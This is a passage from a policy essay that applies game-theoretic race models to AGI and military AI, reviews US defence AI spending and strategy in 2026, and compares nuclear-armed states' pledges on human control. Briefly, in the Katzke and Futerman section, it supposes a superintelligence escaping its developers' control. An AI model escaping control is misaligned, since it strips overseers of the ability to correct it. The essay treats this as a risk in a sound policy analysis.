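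Their account of long-range missiles is more relevant to AI, because states have trouble judging a rival's progress in AI. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles without proving it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A state that wrongly thinks it is losing may therefore hurry more than one that knows its true position. However, the case shows a rush to build and is weaker evidence that anyone gave up safety.

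Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser tests or fields its system too, so that its carelessness adds to the danger. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. In the earlier example, where no state knows its own or any rival's capability, two states that contribute equally to overall safety run a risk of 25 per cent, compared with zero when only the winner's system matters. Extending the calculation to more states gives 56 per cent instead of 33 with three states, and 69 per cent instead of 50 with four.

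A state may also wait until it understands a technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, include this choice in a two-state model in which a disaster is worse than losing. The effect of a closer race then depends on the state that is behind:

- If enmity is moderate, or that state is too weak to have much chance, it does not gamble on a risky system. The danger increases if it catches up.
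- If enmity is high and the state is fairly capable, it gambles because it would otherwise probably lose. The danger decreases if it catches up, since it then has a fair chance of winning without the gamble.

By this reasoning, export controls that kept a capable and hostile rival only slightly behind could make it more reckless. A third state would increase the danger if it were close enough to hope to win but so far behind that it would have to take risks to do so. A much weaker state might make no difference.

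Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state fields a cautious version with a 5 per cent risk of disaster because the most powerful version has a 25 per cent risk. If engineers reduce the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent and the state switches to it, the risk triples. Further safety improvements eventually reduce the risk again.

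### The suicide region

Each of these models leaves a competitor some reason to be careful, because its own safety affects the chance of disaster. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, that reason disappears. Two states are close to AGI and each can deploy it now or let the other go first. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the winner, *π* the probability that it works as intended, *D* the damage each state suffers if it does not, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets nothing, the expected results are:

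- for the state that deploys: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other state: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A state prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, no matter how much damage a disaster would do.

Suppose *π* is 80 per cent, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, which makes the threshold 12.5. If *V* is 20, a state expects to lose 14 by deploying and 20 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys, although both states would be better off if nobody did. Without a rival, it would wait until *V* reached 37.5, where the expected gain covers the expected damage. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region. A worse disaster raises only the upper limit, so if *D* were 1,000, the region would extend from 12.5 to 262.5.

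A nuclear first strike gives a different result. Let *π* now be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not. Waiting keeps the peace, which is worth 0, so a state should strike only if *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* is positive. With the same numbers, *V* must exceed 37.5, and this threshold rises with *D*.

Tan removes this restraint from the AGI race by assuming that the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot strike back. Suppose instead that some of the loser's submarines survive, and that the winner faces a 20 per cent chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 100. The threshold for deploying then rises from 12.5 to 32.5, or to 112.5 if retaliation is certain. Tan's own equations show that a penalty on the deploying state alone raises its threshold. Fearon's reasons for expecting the ability to retaliate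 to survive are therefore also reasons to doubt that the suicide region would be as large as Tan suggests.

The winner could avoid retaliation by not trying to dominate anyone, but the loser would then keep part of the prize. If the loser keeps a quarter, the threshold doubles to 25. If it keeps half, neither state has any reason to deploy first.

The result also depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival would do so only with probability *q*, a state that waits has some chance of avoiding the disaster altogether, and the threshold becomes

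(*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

With *D* at 100 and *q* at one half, this is 25. With *D* at 1,000, it rises to 37.5, three times Tan's figure, even if *q* is 90 per cent. The size of the disaster matters unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Tan defends that assumption by saying that the race has already started, but a government that has begun a programme can still decide not to deploy the result.

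Tan asserts that the result holds for any number of states, without deriving it. Additional rivals bring *q* closer to 1. If each has an even chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 50 per cent with one rival, 75 per cent with two and 88 per cent with three. With *D* at 100, the threshold falls from 25 to 19 and then to 16. A third competitor therefore weakens the deterrent effect of a shared disaster, and a fourth weakens it further, but by less.

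States have a stronger incentive to deploy first when they trust their own engineers more than their rivals', and every state in a race can believe that it is the safest. If a state thinks its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's has 70 per cent, deploying first appears to reduce the expected damage by 10. This is enough to offset the whole downside of deployment, so the threshold falls to zero.

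Tan also predicts that a smaller accident would not slow the race, since learning that *D* is large does not change the threshold. But an accident can also lower a state's estimate of *π*, which does affect the threshold. If both states' estimates fall from 80 to 50 per cent, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20.

### Two arguments for holding back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume the same decisive advantage as Tan but include two risks that Tan leaves out. A rival that fears losing its deterrent could attack, and the few people who control a successful system could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman also leave open what the rival will choose, which makes the race a stag hunt.

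They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. If any one of several rivals could spoil the result by racing, the chance that each will hold back must exceed 33 per cent with two rivals and 48 per cent with three. These thresholds are still low because the example assumes that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race.

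In another, less reassuring example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. It would wait if the Chinese probability were below 10 per cent. But if there are two independent rivals at 6 per cent each, the chance that at least one builds superintelligence is nearly 12 per cent, which is enough to start the race even though neither rival alone would be.

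Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a disaster would have to be for a moratorium to serve a state's own interest. Each of two states either pauses to make its system safe or races with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster −*C*. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the race is winner-takes-all. If the states are equally capable and luck plays a fairly small part in who wins, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

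The cost of disaster, *C*, affects each state's choice in this model because pausing makes a disaster less likely. If the rival races, a state that pauses reduces the risk from 15 to about 12 per cent, since it will sometimes win anyway. If the rival also pauses, the risk is zero. The outcome for two equal states therefore depends on *C*. When *C* is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, both pause regardless of what they expect. If luck plays a larger part, these limits can fall to 0.8 and 2.2, which agrees with the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that indecisive races are safer.

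Roussel and colleagues model only two states but expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium. Extending their formulas to several equal states supports this expectation.

| States | Smallest *C* at which a state pauses if all the others pause | Smallest *C* at which it pauses even if all the others race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 13.8 |

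If *C* is 2, two states can sustain a moratorium but three cannot. If *C* is 5, four states can sustain one as long as they trust one another. Going from two states to three makes more difference than going from three to four.

Unequal states can reach a less stable result. Suppose *C* is 2 and one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the state that is behind races because it has little chance otherwise, much like the gambling laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The more responsible state's restraint may therefore not be returned.

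Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite statements by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but states can be concerned about superintelligence and still think a lead is worth the risk. Roussel and colleagues also note that a moratorium could be in a state's interest and still not be feasible, if nobody could verify it.

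The three models disagree mainly about whether one state's restraint can prevent a disaster. It can if a rival might reciprocate or if the careful state might still win the race, but not if the rival is certain to deploy AGI regardless, as Tan assumes. More elaborate mathematics will not settle which assumption is right, because that depends on governments and technology.

### Ordinary military machine learning

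With drones and targeting software, unlike the AGI in these models, a lead brings only a partial advantage, most failures are local, and the competition never ends with one winner. These differences mostly favour caution.

A smaller prize lowers *e*. In the simplest version of the Armstrong model, with *µ* at 1 and *e* at 0.1, all nine nuclear-armed states could compete without giving up any safety. The effect is weaker if each state knows its own capability. For two states, reducing *e* from 0.5 to 0.1 then lowers the risk only from 56 to 39 per cent, because a tiny cut in safety can still decide the contest when luck plays no part. Luck reduces the incentive to make such cuts, and it can play a large part here because turning software into military power is difficult.

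A local failure hurts only the state that took the shortcut. In Tan's model, *D* then appears only in the first line, and the threshold for deploying returns to 37.5. The Armstrong model changes in the same direction. If one state's failure leaves the others halfway between winning and losing, with *µ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 13 per cent with three states and 20 per cent with four, instead of 33 and 50. The risk is lower because a state has less need to outpace a rival whose system may fail. This assumes that the people who approve a system suffer when it fails, which may not be true of a minister who wants quick results or a company paid on delivery.

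Repeating the competition has mixed effects. A state that falls behind can try again, so losing one round matters less, and everyone learns from small failures how reliable the technology is. But all the competitors keep fielding systems, so the risks accumulate, and a 5 per cent risk each year becomes a 40 per cent risk over ten years. A model that counts the loser's carelessness as well as the winner's is therefore a better guide to military AI than one that counts only the winner's.

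Software that could find a rival's missile submarines most resembles the prize in the AGI models, because a state without it might lose its deterrent. It therefore gives insecure states the strongest reason to hurry. Mistaking a whale for a submarine would waste time in peacetime but could help start a war during a crisis.

Nuclear warning software has the opposite combination, with a modest prize for being first and a shared disaster. A state benefits from better warning whether or not its rivals have it, so it gains little by being first. A mistaken launch would devastate its target and probably the state that made the mistake. Tan's cancellation does not apply, because each state fields its own system and so adds to the risk. If every system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a mistaken launch, the total risk is about 2 per cent with two states, 3 per cent with three and 4 per cent with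 four, and any state that holds back lowers the total.

More competitors increase the harm that a state ignores when it hurries to field military AI. If a nuclear war would hurt all the competing states equally and each considers only its own losses, each ignores half the expected damage when there are two states, two thirds when there are three, and three quarters when there are four. More competitors need not make a state hurry, however, because they hardly change what it gains or risks by doing so.

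## Whether the military AI competition behaves like an arms race

The models of safety and speed assume that competitors respond to one another. Premise 4 is that real governments do too, so when one state fields AI early, its rivals also hurry. If so, the competition over military AI should meet the tests scholars use to identify an arms race.

### What counts as an arms race

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used a definition that Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979. It requires:

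- two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other
- abnormally fast growth in the military spending of both at the same time
- military competition between them as the cause of that growth, instead of domestic pressures

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Spending doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent and in less than four at 20 per cent. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually rapid growth.

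The condition about causes matters most for premise 4 and is the hardest to check, because two states' spending can rise together without either reacting to the other.

### Scharre's argument that there was no AI arms race

Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals who paid close attention to each other, but he argued that spending on military AI fell short of an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. Scharre also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

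The 0.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the size of AI spending while Wallace's test concerns growth. Adding five percentage points to the growth of a $700 billion budget would have required AI spending to rise by $35 billion in one year, to eight times its previous level. An intense competition in a cheap technology could therefore fail this test.

In any case, Scharre did not think the competition was safe. He called it a security dilemma, and one of the two outcomes he worried about was a contest in speed, in which each side automates more decisions to keep up until people lose control of the fighting. Regulators dealt with a similar problem in automated stock trading by halting trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can impose a halt on rival armed forces.

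The other was a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which states skip tests to field AI before their competitors. Armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but they also accept accidents as part of their work. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Scharre's clearest example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

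The V-22 shows that a military can cut tests on a machine whose failure will kill its own troops. But its programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor. Scharre's other example, the F-35 fighter, went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment. A slow bureaucracy can therefore still rush testing, and a government can do so without competing against a rival.

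### American spending in 2026

The budget figures have grown a great deal since Scharre wrote. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The year before, it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

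The whole request was for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That implies a current budget of about $1,056 billion. If all the infrastructure money is new, the two increases total about $86 billion and would add 8 percentage points to the budget's growth. On top of normal growth of 4 or 5 per cent, that would take the United States past Wallace's threshold.

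Much of this money would not buy machine learning. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks the $53.6 billion down into $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supply, only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for staff and internal systems. The Pentagon had already planned to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. The number of such drones is a poor measure of AI, since a person can steer them.

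The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office set up in 2025 to speed up drone purchases, was about 240 times its current budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure "consolidates" all the department's work on uncrewed systems, so part of the increase comes from a change in bookkeeping.

Congress has also been unwilling to pay.

| Stage | Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
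|---|---|
| Received for fiscal 2026 | $0.2 billion |
| Requested for fiscal 2027, April 2026 | $54.6 billion |
| House committee's bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill, November 2026 | $3 billion |

The administration had put most of the money into a separate $350 billion package that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. The House committee called this "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a package of that size was "not going to happen". He thought a smaller package would first have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

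Even $3 billion would be 13 times what the office received for fiscal 2026, so the programme would still grow. But Congress would probably not cut the request by about 95 per cent over a dispute about budget procedure if it believed it was in a desperate race. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has also described the extra money as a one-time investment, whereas an arms race requires sustained growth.

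If the reconciliation package fails, the Pentagon may buy fewer expensive weapons to protect its spending on cheap autonomous ones, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. Autonomous weapons programs would then grow quickly while total spending did not, and Wallace's test would not detect the growth. The test suits battleships and missiles, which are expensive enough to noticeably affect total spending.

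### What American officials are responding to

A better test of premise 4 is whether officials cite a rival's AI when they explain their decisions. In January 2026 Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "speed wins", used the phrase "AI arms race" and told the armed forces to build on their lead over America's adversaries. But the public text doesn't name those adversaries or describe any foreign AI system, though a classified annex may.

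The strategy does name the pace of innovation in American companies as a source of the pressure. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, likewise promised to match "the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that these companies compete for profit and that the leading ones are not building weapons.

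| American decision | Main reason officials gave | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release (January 2026) | Commercial models improve too fast to use old ones | Commercial supply |
| Ask for four times as much for drones and autonomy (April 2026) | Drone fighting in Ukraine | Imitation |
| Add money for drones, munitions and missile defence (Senate committee, November 2026) | Four aligned adversaries, and shortages exposed by American operations in 2026 | Rivalry and the country's own experience |
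| Move $69 billion from one-time to regular funding (Senate committee, November 2026) | Stable funding | Domestic politics |

The drone request is a good example of imitation. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Ukraine is neither a rival of the United States nor a nuclear-armed state. American planners may worry that China or Russia will learn the same lesson, but the United States would have reason to copy a weapon that works even if it had only one possible enemy.

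The Senate's reasons fit premise 4 best. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it calls "increasingly aligned". Three of these four have nuclear weapons, so the committee is counting several rivals together, as Krepinevich feared planners would. But the statement describes the threat in terms of these states' behaviour and changes in warfare generally, not AI that any of them has fielded. The spending reflects the same broad concerns, with $47.2 billion for munitions and $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

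### China, Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

American budgets show only one side of a possible arms race. The record for China suggests that it developed military AI in parallel with the United States more than in response to it. China's state-owned missile company began applying deep learning to radar in 2015, three years before the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of an army college in Nanjing, wrote about AI changing the rules of war. Scharre cites him among Chinese authors who imagined a battlefield too fast for human decisions. Less than two months later, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked in a speech how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each country was already preparing for capabilities that the other had not yet fielded.

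Anticipating what rivals will do can still make a state rush, and such expectations are harder to disprove than fears about a visible weapon. In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security predicted that Russia and China would field AI with less testing than the United States, though this prediction is not evidence that they have done so. The commission recommended that the United States improve its own testing rather than reduce it, and wanted Washington to explain to its rivals how an unsafe system could accidentally escalate a conflict.

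The war in Ukraine gives Russia a more immediate reason to automate its weapons than a rival's AI programme does, because a drone that works despite jamming is useful at once. Russia would have this reason even if no other country had nuclear weapons. The war is not entirely separate from nuclear rivalry, though, since Russia may also see it as a contest with the United States, Britain and France, which support Ukraine. Israel's position is similar to Russia's, since its main enemies have no nuclear weapons.

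India and Pakistan would be a clearer test, because each plans against the other and they fought as recently as May 2025. However, the projects Saalman found in India do not show that either country sped up its military AI work because the other had.

### Has competition shortened testing?

The American evidence of an arms race is much stronger than it was in 2021. In May of that year Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, ordered a framework for testing and monitoring AI as part of a policy on "responsible AI". Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and requires them to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

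| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. | Military AI is a race, and officials should weigh risks as they would in a war. |
| January 2026 | New commercial models must be ready for use within 30 days of their public release. | The forces should not work with models that are months or years old. |
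| October 2026 | Officials must look for rules that slow adoption and can change without Congress. | Cut red tape and help new contractors produce on a large scale. |

In a January 2026 speech coinciding with the strategy's release, Hegseth said the department now treated obstacles in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy also orders monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, and measures of how much it is used and how it affects missions. It sets no comparable target for reliability. A project leader who wants a good report therefore has a stronger reason to finish quickly than to look for faults.

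These orders allow officials to skip tests, but they are not evidence that officials have skipped any. They are still the most direct link yet between talk of a race and weaker checks, because the same document contains both.

Other evidence suggests more testing, at least of some kinds. The Army is giving drone developers greater use of its test ranges, where soldiers can tell them what does not work, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group tests systems with companies before the armed services adopt them. Congress can also write requirements into law that the waiver board cannot waive. Both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence act called for AI governance rules and for teams to oversee and assess models, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The Pentagon also commits money more slowly than Hegseth's language suggests.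 Nearly a year after Congress passed an earlier one-time package, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

Quick trials in the field suit some systems better than others. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 uses. The chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent after 100 trials and about 95 per cent after 3,000. An army that buys hundreds of thousands of cheap drones can run 3,000 trials in weeks and lose little when one crashes, but nobody can test nuclear warning software that many times against a real attack. Replacing formal tests with experience may therefore be sensible for drones and dangerous for software that informs nuclear decisions, yet the January strategy applies to the whole department.

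### The case for moving faster

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people intend. A soldier can die because a system failed, but also because a useful system was still waiting for approval. Whitney said that drones now change within weeks, while American defence production usually takes years. Hegseth is not alone in wanting speed, since the senators who refused the administration's budget plan also complained about slow purchases of new technology.

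Whether he is right depends heavily on how likely a war is. Suppose a defence against drones would save 50 lives in each month of fighting, and another two months of tests would have an even chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people. The tests would then save 10 lives on average. During a war, the delay would lead to 100 deaths, so the army should field the system at once. If the chance of fighting in those two months is only 1 per cent, the delay would lead to one death on average, so the tests are worth doing. The two choices are equally good when the chance is 10 per cent.

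Hegseth told officials to judge such trade-offs "as if we were at war", which amounts to assuming a 100 per cent chance of war. American forces did fight in 2026, so this is not absurd for the weapons they were using, but it is a poor rule for other weapons. Even in a war, the rule fails when a fault could cause a nuclear exchange. If such an exchange would kill a million people, tests with a 1-in-5,000 chance of preventing it would save 200 lives on average, twice the number lost through the delay.

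In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made a different argument for speed, saying that the United States should compete fiercely for superintelligence so that it could later use part of its lead to make the technology safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader who is further ahead can be more cautious. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes both that China would not attack before America succeeded and that an American government would use its lead for safety. They also fear that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

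Hegseth's strategy is a small piece of evidence for the second of these doubts. He claims that the United States already leads in military AI, and he uses that lead as a reason to go faster. Ordinary military software is not superintelligence, and a government might become more careful as the stakes rose. But the United States has not yet given up any of its claimed lead to be more careful.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

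Scharre advised governments in 2021 not to claim that there was an "AI arms race", because other states might take this as a reason to cut their own tests. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Its public statements and behaviour do not suggest to them that it is trying to get there before the United States, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may believe the story but also gain from it.

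They doubt that even the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. It now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed it was in a decisive race with China. The sales may only show that commercial interests prevailed within the government, but that would still count against premise 4, that rivalry will outweigh such interests.

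The finding about China rests on public behaviour, which could look much the same if China had a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite a news report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Even a lack of interest in superintelligence would not imply restraint in military AI. China's 2017 strategy aimed for a "first mover advantage" in AI, and a government can buy targeting software quickly without believing that machines will soon surpass people at everything.

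An American congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and officials have spoken of a race with China ever since. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still see no matching Chinese effort, which would be surprising if race talk easily provoked races. They warn that the talk could still provoke such an effort. China may be slow to respond, or it may have concluded from American chip exports that the United States was not acting on its words.

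The effect is easier to see inside the United States. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Senator Ted Cruz has used the race with China to argue against burdening AI developers with rules. Hegseth likewise calls military AI a race and concludes that officials should remove obstacles to it. Believing in a race can therefore weaken testing in one country even if no other country responds, much as the Americans built missiles in the late 1950s to close a gap that did not exist.

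It is hard to tell how much the belief in an arms race influences policy. Officials who are tired of slow procurement would probably want fewer rules anyway, and citing a foreign threat helps them persuade a reluctant bureaucracy. The change of policy between Hicks and Hegseth supports this reading. The United States had the same nuclear rivals in 2021 and 2026. China's arsenal had grown, but a new administration had also taken office that was hostile to AI regulation in general.

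### How far premise 4 holds

The United States is hurrying to field military AI, and since January 2026 its defence department has treated some of its own safety checks as obstacles. This confirms the danger that Scharre considered most serious in 2021, when he could report less evidence of it. Premise 4 also requires that the United States be hurrying in response to what rivals have fielded, and there is little evidence of that. American officials mention adversaries in general terms, but when they explain particular decisions they refer mostly to commercial AI, the war in Ukraine and their own shortages.

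Premise 4 is most plausible as a claim about expectations. Chinese and American officers were each preparing for the other's fast machines before those machines existed, and a government that expects its rival to cut corners may do so first. But a single rival is enough to create this pressure, and the government may be wrong about what that rival is doing. The premise would have stronger support if China or Russia shortened tests and cited American deployments or Hegseth's strategy as the reason.

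## Whether several nuclear rivals can agree on restraint

Premise 5 is that competition weakens the limits on AI in nuclear decisions. So far these limits are promises, with no treaty or inspections to back them. Most were made after Johnson warned in 2022 that the consensus was fragile.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself. Russia, India and Pakistan have since made their own statements, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

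| State | Main wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | How much of the information AI may produce |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | How much of the information AI may produce |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) and over all relevant weapon systems (2025) | AI in warning and advice |
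| Russia | Human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Which tasks need a human |
| India | Human control over "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (2026) | AI in warning and advice |
| Pakistan | Support for human control over nuclear use, and for a 2024 international text that repeats the British and French wording | How much of the information AI may produce |
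| Israel and North Korea | The factsheet lists no statement | Everything |

The word "informing" matters most, because it extends a pledge from the launch order to the warnings and advice that come before it. In 2012 the Pentagon defined a human "in the loop" as someone who must select and authorise a weapon's targets, but governments have not agreed on a similar definition for warnings or advice. The wording therefore allows for an officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI assessment, and who is involved in informing the decision but has hardly any control over it. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which implies that those systems may use AI.

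The American wording has also varied. The 2022 version covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, and the 2026 version omits those words. A strict reader could conclude that one human somewhere in the process is now enough, although the change may only be an abbreviation. The policy Congress wrote into law for fiscal 2025 requires human action only in carrying out the president's decision. Shanahan notes that a draft American declaration on military AI contained the nuclear pledge, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

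Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is convenient for a government that wants few constraints, but it is also correct. Pakistan uses "meaningful human control" in its own statement, so the two states could not easily agree on wording even though both favour human control. The Arms Control Association finds that the major nuclear-armed states are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

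Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise publicly how it would control them. North Korea seems further from a pledge, because its 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, although "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine.

### One refusal and the restraint of others

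In a stag hunt, one state's refusal to hold back can lead all the others to abandon restraint. This is a serious problem for drones and targeting software, because a force that holds back alone may lose battles, but a much smaller one for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If North Korea automated its retaliation, its missiles would fly no faster. The United States would gain nothing by automating its own launches in reply, and would have more reason to avoid anything that could set off the North Korean system. The main exception is a rival that could use automation to prepare a surprise attack more quickly, leaving its victim less warning.

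The least secure state has the least reason to sign a strict agreement, because it may gain the most from automation. Pakistan's support for human control is only weak evidence against this, because the principle is loose enough that it barely restricts Pakistan. A ban on AI in early warning would be a better test of Pakistan's willingness to accept limits.

More states also bring more quarrels that can interrupt a negotiation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how pursuing restraint can improve relations between rivals and so make more restraint possible. The superpowers had to do this only with each other, but governments now have to do it in several unequal pairs and groups of three at once. Suppose each pair of states has an 80 per cent chance of being on speaking terms, independently of the other pairs. Two states can then negotiate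 80 per cent of the time. Three states form three pairs, which are all on speaking terms only 51 per cent of the time. With five states and ten pairs, the figure is 11 per cent.

American nuclear talks with both Russia and China have broken down over disputes that were not about nuclear weapons. The United States ended its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China met American officials to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023 but declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

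### Why equal ceilings do not suit three unequal powers

New START set the same ceiling for the United States and Russia. In Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, Nelson and O'Hanlon explain why the United States, Russia and China cannot simply do the same. The United States would not let Russia and China each match it, because the two are aligned. Russia and China would not accept a combined total for themselves below that of the United States, Britain and France.

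Suppose the American and Russian ceilings return to 1,550 deployed warheads, and Britain and France keep the 400 they now deploy between them. The United States, Britain and France could then deploy 1,950 warheads in total. Russia and China could deploy 3,100 if China had the same ceiling as Russia, but only 1,850 if China's ceiling were 300. A Chinese ceiling of 400 would make the two groups equal and still leave China well below the United States.

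Unequal ceilings can therefore meet both conditions. China could accept a ceiling of 400 warheads and still deploy almost twelve times as many as it did in January 2026, but its formal rank would be far below that of the United States and Russia. This solution fails if the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, because they would demand 400 more warheads than the United States to offset Britain and France. American opinion has moved toward matching both. In Weaver and Woolf's *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (2024), Weaver concluded that deterring both rivals might require more than 1,550 deployed warheads.

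China has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that when the United States asks China to stop building weapons, China asks it to cut 2,000 of its own. That would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700, still nearly three times China's. According to the Arms Control Association, Xi did not repeat the demand for prior cuts in his statement before that month's summit in Shenzhen. This one omission is weak evidence of a change, and Kang still describes the demand as China's position in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

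Nelson and O'Hanlon would start with transparency rather than caps on nuclear forces. Governments would exchange data, declare what forces they intend to build and endorse rough benchmarks that discourage large increases. Britain and France would take part from the start, and India, Pakistan and Israel might join later. The aim is to keep planners from assuming the worst about their rivals, the same assumption that makes an unseen AI programme alarming.

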